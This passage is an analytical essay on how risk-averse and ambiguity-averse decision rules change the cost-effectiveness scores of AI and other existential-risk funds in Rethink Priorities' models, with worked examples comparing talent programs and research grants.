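Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities compared two hypothetical existential-risk projects with work on global health and animal welfare. The risky project had a higher expected value than the conservative one, but it was less likely to have any effect and, if it had one, less likely to do good. Duffy modeled each project twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

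A related analysis by Duffy gives an idea of the probabilities involved. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk by Duffy's colleague Clatterbuck (2024), describes a scenario in which a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has an 11% chance of lowering the risk, a 9% chance of raising it and an 80% chance of doing nothing. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the expected gain would be only 2% of the benefit, and it would fall to zero if the 55% fell to 50%. Duffy assumed a smaller harm, which leaves more room for error in the 55% estimate. If the harm were half as large as the benefit, the expected gain would be 6.5% of the benefit.

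Clatterbuck concludes that a project that greatly reduces risk can tolerate a low chance of success and a fair chance of backfiring. For more realistic reductions in risk, the chance and consequences of backfiring become extremely important.

The 2023 study applied several of the rules described earlier. A version of Buchak's rule and weighted linear utility both gave a project credit only for a catastrophe it actually averted. Another rule gave credit for lowering the chance of catastrophe but was averse to uncertainty about the size and direction of the change. The last was Buchak's rule applied to the state of the world, with and without ambiguity aversion.

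The table gives the results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 spent, and −3 means a loss of at least 1,000. The table also includes the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, for comparison.

| Rule | Risky, long-lasting | Conservative, long-lasting | Risky, shorter | Conservative, shorter | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
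| Expected value | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Buchak's rule on the difference made, moderate aversion | −5 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Weighted linear utility, moderate aversion | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in risk, lower ambiguity aversion | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Change in risk, higher ambiguity aversion | −5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Buchak's rule on the state of the world, no ambiguity aversion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
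| Buchak's rule on the state of the world, higher ambiguity aversion | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two risk-averse rules, the risky project ranked below doing nothing even with slight aversion. The conservative project still ranked above doing nothing with low aversion, but not with moderate aversion.

Duffy measured aversion by the minimum chance of success someone would require to prefer a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. The threshold is 1% for someone who maximizes expected value. Under her version of Buchak's rule, someone who requires 3% would fund none of the existential-risk projects. If the rule weights probabilities by the power k, as in the earlier calculations, 3% corresponds to a k of about 1.3, and the 5% that Duffy calls moderate corresponds to about 1.5. Both are well below 2.6, roughly where Buchak suggests risk aversion stops being reasonable.

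An example with invented numbers shows that slight downside aversion can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose a risky project has a 2 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, while a conservative project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting one and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The risky project has a slightly higher expected value, but it becomes worse than doing nothing when k exceeds about 1.07. The conservative project stays better than doing nothing until k reaches about 1.23. At a k of 1.2, a 1 in 10,000 chance of success is weighted as 1 in 63,000, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is weighted as 1.2 in 10,000.

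By contrast, applying the rule to the state of the world, without ambiguity aversion, left the long-lasting projects 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the best alternatives, which were cage-free hen campaigns and a hypothetical project to improve the water on shrimp farms. The risky project also stayed ahead of the conservative one.

The two projects differed most clearly under ambiguity aversion. At the lower level of aversion, both projects still scored as beneficial, but the conservative one overtook the risky one. At the higher level, the risky project scored as worse than nothing, while the conservative project's score did not change. An ambiguity-averse funder would therefore care less about a project's expected value than about how certain it is to do good.

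The scores depend on the assumed probabilities, many of which Duffy describes as guesses or considered judgments. The study also covers only a single donation at one point in time and excludes side effects. The earlier calculations for pools of independent programs suggest that a funder with a large portfolio might get different results.

### Simulating projects that backfire

Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 as part of the same research series. The model draws 150,000 samples from the input distributions a user chooses. In each simulation, it also randomly assigns whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. A success counts in full, a failure as zero and a backfire as a loss.

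A simpler model could multiply every result by the chance of success. That would give the right average if failures did no harm. But a project with a 30% chance of failing would appear to deliver 70% of its benefit every time, so a risk-averse rule would not penalize it for the chance of failure.

For existential risk, the model assumes that a project changes the danger for a few decades and then has no further effect. In most simulations, the project doesn't change whether the catastrophe happens. In a few, the project prevents human extinction, and in a few others it causes it. By default, the model includes a nontrivial chance that an AI project raises the risk.

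These rare cases make the average hard to estimate. When a user allows for a long future, the estimated value of a project can be positive in one run and negative in the next, even with 150,000 samples. Rethink Priorities found that the estimates stabilized only after billions of simulations.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a project averts a catastrophe in one of every 50,000 simulations and causes a catastrophe in one of every 100,000, and that all catastrophes are equally bad. A run of 150,000 simulations would contain three successes and 1.5 backfires on average, but in about 17% of runs the backfires would outnumber the successes, and the project would appear harmful by chance. The real model is even less stable because the size of the future at stake also varies enormously between simulations.

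The model draws most of its inputs independently, and more samples can't correct the results if that assumption is wrong. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. The earlier example, in which the harm weight rose with the number of capabilities careers, had the same problem on a smaller scale.

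### The Cross-Cause Fund model

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). These include the Frontier AI Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. The Cross-Cause Fund gave out more than $700,000 in its first round. Rethink Priorities discloses a conflict of interest because it has received grants from Longview.

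A new model decides the split. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes four steps:

1. Simulate each fund's effects thousands to millions of times, which gives a distribution of results per dollar in units such as human life-years.
2. Define several worldviews. Each is a set of positions on questions such as how much animals matter, how to treat risk and how far to trust estimates of long-term effects, along with a probability that the set is right.
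3. Use each worldview to turn every fund's distribution into a single score.
4. Combine the scores and allocate the money $2 million at a time, reducing a fund's cost-effectiveness as it receives more.

The model handles harm in the third step, where it uses a worldview's risk profile to reduce a distribution to one number. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the main profiles. The neutral profile takes the expected value. The "downside critical" profile applies loss aversion with a factor of five. The "upside skeptical" profile counts results in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. A combined profile makes both adjustments. Other profiles use versions of weighted linear utility in which gains count for less as they get larger, while the weight on losses rises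 toward two.

The table below shows the value of the running example's rare-disaster gamble under each profile, in safety-years. The last column adds the 2.5% chance of an extra 540 safety-years.

| Risk profile | Program | Grants | Program with rare success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.5 | 18.8 | 40 |
| Upside skeptical | 26.2 | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| Downside critical | −23.5 | 14.8 | −10.0 |
| Combined | −24.9 | 14.7 | −23.1 |

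Multiplying losses by five changes the ranking, but skepticism about extreme successes doesn't, even though it removes most of the value of finding an exceptional founder. A funder who is cautious about inflated benefits therefore can't assume that a downside-critical profile reflects that caution.

Each worldview also has two factors between 0 and 1 for each of six time periods, the last starting 500 years from now. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future smaller than the simulations assume. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that the best guess about whether the effects are good or bad is arbitrary. A factor of 0 leaves the period out, much as DiGiovanni would suspend judgment about it. A factor of 0.5 halves both benefits and harms, so it can't change the sign of a fund's effect within a period.

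Multiplying the far-future effects of existential-risk funds by a small factor does little to limit their influence. In a published example, these funds' effects after 500 years are on the order of 10³² life-years. Multiplying that by one in a trillion leaves 10²⁰, while GiveWell's global health fund has a total score of about 20,000. The two are comparable only if the factor is zero or extremely close to it.

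Both factors were added after the model's launch version, which had one discount per time period. The number of methods for combining worldviews has also fallen from nine to six since launch.

### The AI fund's scores

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for several funds from a pre-launch dataset dated March 31, 2026. These aren't the current model's scores, but they show how much the choice of risk profile can matter. The worldview in the example counts only humans and weights effects after 500 years at 0.1.

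| Fund | Neutral | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The scores of all three existential-risk funds go from positive to negative when the model discounts their best simulations, but the AI fund's score changes far more than the others. Its loss is about 25 times as large as its neutral gain, while Sentinel Bio's loss is about a twentieth of its gain. The AI fund's two scores imply that the top 2.5% of its simulations contribute roughly 2.8 × 10³¹ and the rest roughly −2.7 × 10³¹. The neutral score is the sum of these totals, which nearly cancel, so an error of about 4% in either could reverse its sign.

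A project can have no effect in most simulations and still have a very negative average if a minority end in disaster. The negative scores therefore don't require the walkthrough's explanation that the model takes the most likely outcome to be slightly harmful. The scores also don't show how likely harm is, because a small chance of an enormous loss and a larger chance of a smaller loss can produce the same average.

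Under the skeptical profile, all the money in the example goes to GiveWell. The profile reduces the weight of the best results but adds no extra penalty for harm. Harms still determine the score, because the best results no longer outweigh them. A funder who adopts this profile just to guard against exaggerated promises could therefore end up treating the AI fund as dangerous.

Giving the far future more weight can also count against these funds, even though it usually favors existential-risk work. In the discussion of the launch, Rethink Priorities explained that a highly risk-averse donor who puts a weight of 1% on effects after 500 years might avoid certain catastrophic-risk funds. If a fund has a high enough chance of raising existential risk, the possibility of permanently harming the long-run future could outweigh the fund's other effects.

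### Combining worldviews

A funder who is unsure which risk profile to use still has to make one allocation. One method, credence-weighted aggregation, divides the budget among worldviews in proportion to their probabilities. In the walkthrough's example, the budget is $10 million, and the upside-skeptical worldview has a probability of 80% and the neutral one 20%. The upside-skeptical share of $8 million goes to GiveWell, and the neutral share of $2 million goes to Sentinel Bio.

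Another method, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio gets the whole $10 million because its neutral score is large enough to give it the highest average, even with a weight of only 20%.

The averaging method is much less favorable to the AI fund. With the scores above, the AI fund's average becomes negative once the skeptical worldview has a probability of about 4%, compared with about 96% for Sentinel Bio. But when the budget is split, a fund can receive money even if it is harmful under one of the worldviews. If the AI fund ranked first under the worldview with the other 20%, it would still receive $2 million, however much damage it would do under the first worldview.

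The recommendation is a weighted average of the allocations from six methods. Rethink Priorities thinks no single method is clearly right, which is a good reason to use several. But choosing the weights is another judgment that affects how much money goes to a fund that might do harm.

Attitudes to risk can affect funding decisions more than the urgency of the problem does. At launch, the model cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of non-AI funds by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would make their work irrelevant. Rethink Priorities reported that raising the cut to 90% moved little additional money to the AI fund. One reason it gave is that a donor still needs a certain attitude to risk to fund projects with a low chance of success.

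### What the model leaves out

The model can't yet compare a talent program with direct research grants. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the model doesn't cover "meta" causes, which include efforts to get more people working on priority problems. The model also leaves out projects' indirect effects, such as a fellow later joining or starting an AI company.

The model reduces a fund's overall effectiveness with each additional grant. Another limitation is that it doesn't distinguish whether this reduction comes from a lower chance of success or a higher chance of harm. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people with different attitudes to risk would weigh the two differently.

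Suppose a second million dollars for the talent program has half the expected value of the first, or 13.25 safety-years instead of 26.5. One reason could be that the second million has a 50% chance of changing nothing and otherwise has the same prospects as the first. Another could be that the organizers have to admit riskier applicants, which raises the chance of disaster from 2.5% to about 5%. A funder who counts losses double would value the second million at 7.0 safety-years in the first case and −11.5 in the second. A model that halves the program's score would give 7.0 in both cases.

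This is a practical problem for talent programs that want to expand, because a larger program may have trouble keeping its admission standards or finding safety jobs for its graduates. Funders could have a similar problem if they run out of good projects and start paying for work with larger spillovers to capabilities.

The harms of different projects may also be connected. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad intervention can damage related ones, especially in policy, and thinks this may matter most for AI grantmakers. The model doesn't fully account for such interactions. If one badly run program made officials distrust AI safety researchers, it would also harm unrelated grantees.

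### Comparing the projects with talent programs and grants

In the running example, the talent program resembles Duffy's risky project because it has the higher expected value and the larger possible loss. The grants resemble the conservative project. Duffy's results suggest that even a fairly mild aversion to doing harm could lead a funder to reject the option with the higher expected value. They also suggest that this funder should want better evidence about the chance that a program backfires before paying for more precise estimates of its benefits.

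This is only an analogy. Duffy didn't base either project on a fellowship or a research grant, and each project almost always leaves the number of catastrophes unchanged, whereas the talent program in the rare-disaster gamble produces 40 safety-years 97.5% of the time. At the level Duffy calls moderate, where k is about 1.54, the program still scores higher than the grants, 19.4 to 18.2.

Changing the unit can change that result. Suppose each safety-year gained lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, and each one lost raises it by the same amount. The program then has about a 39 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 12.5 in a million chance of causing one, compared with about 20 in a million and 1 in a million for the grants. If the funder applies Buchak's rule to catastrophes averted or caused, the grants overtake the program at a k of about 1.05 instead of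 1.64. The program becomes worse than nothing above a k of about 1.10, and the grants above about 1.25.

The ratio of the expected values is unchanged, so the reversal comes entirely from what the funder counts as making a difference. A funder who counts a trained researcher as a success in itself can tolerate far more risk than one who counts only the catastrophes that the researcher's work prevents.

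Talent programs are also not always riskier than grants. A fellowship for policy researchers could be less likely to do net harm than a grant for making AI systems better at conceptual reasoning, which might speed up AI development. So a funder would have to estimate the chance of backfiring for each proposal.
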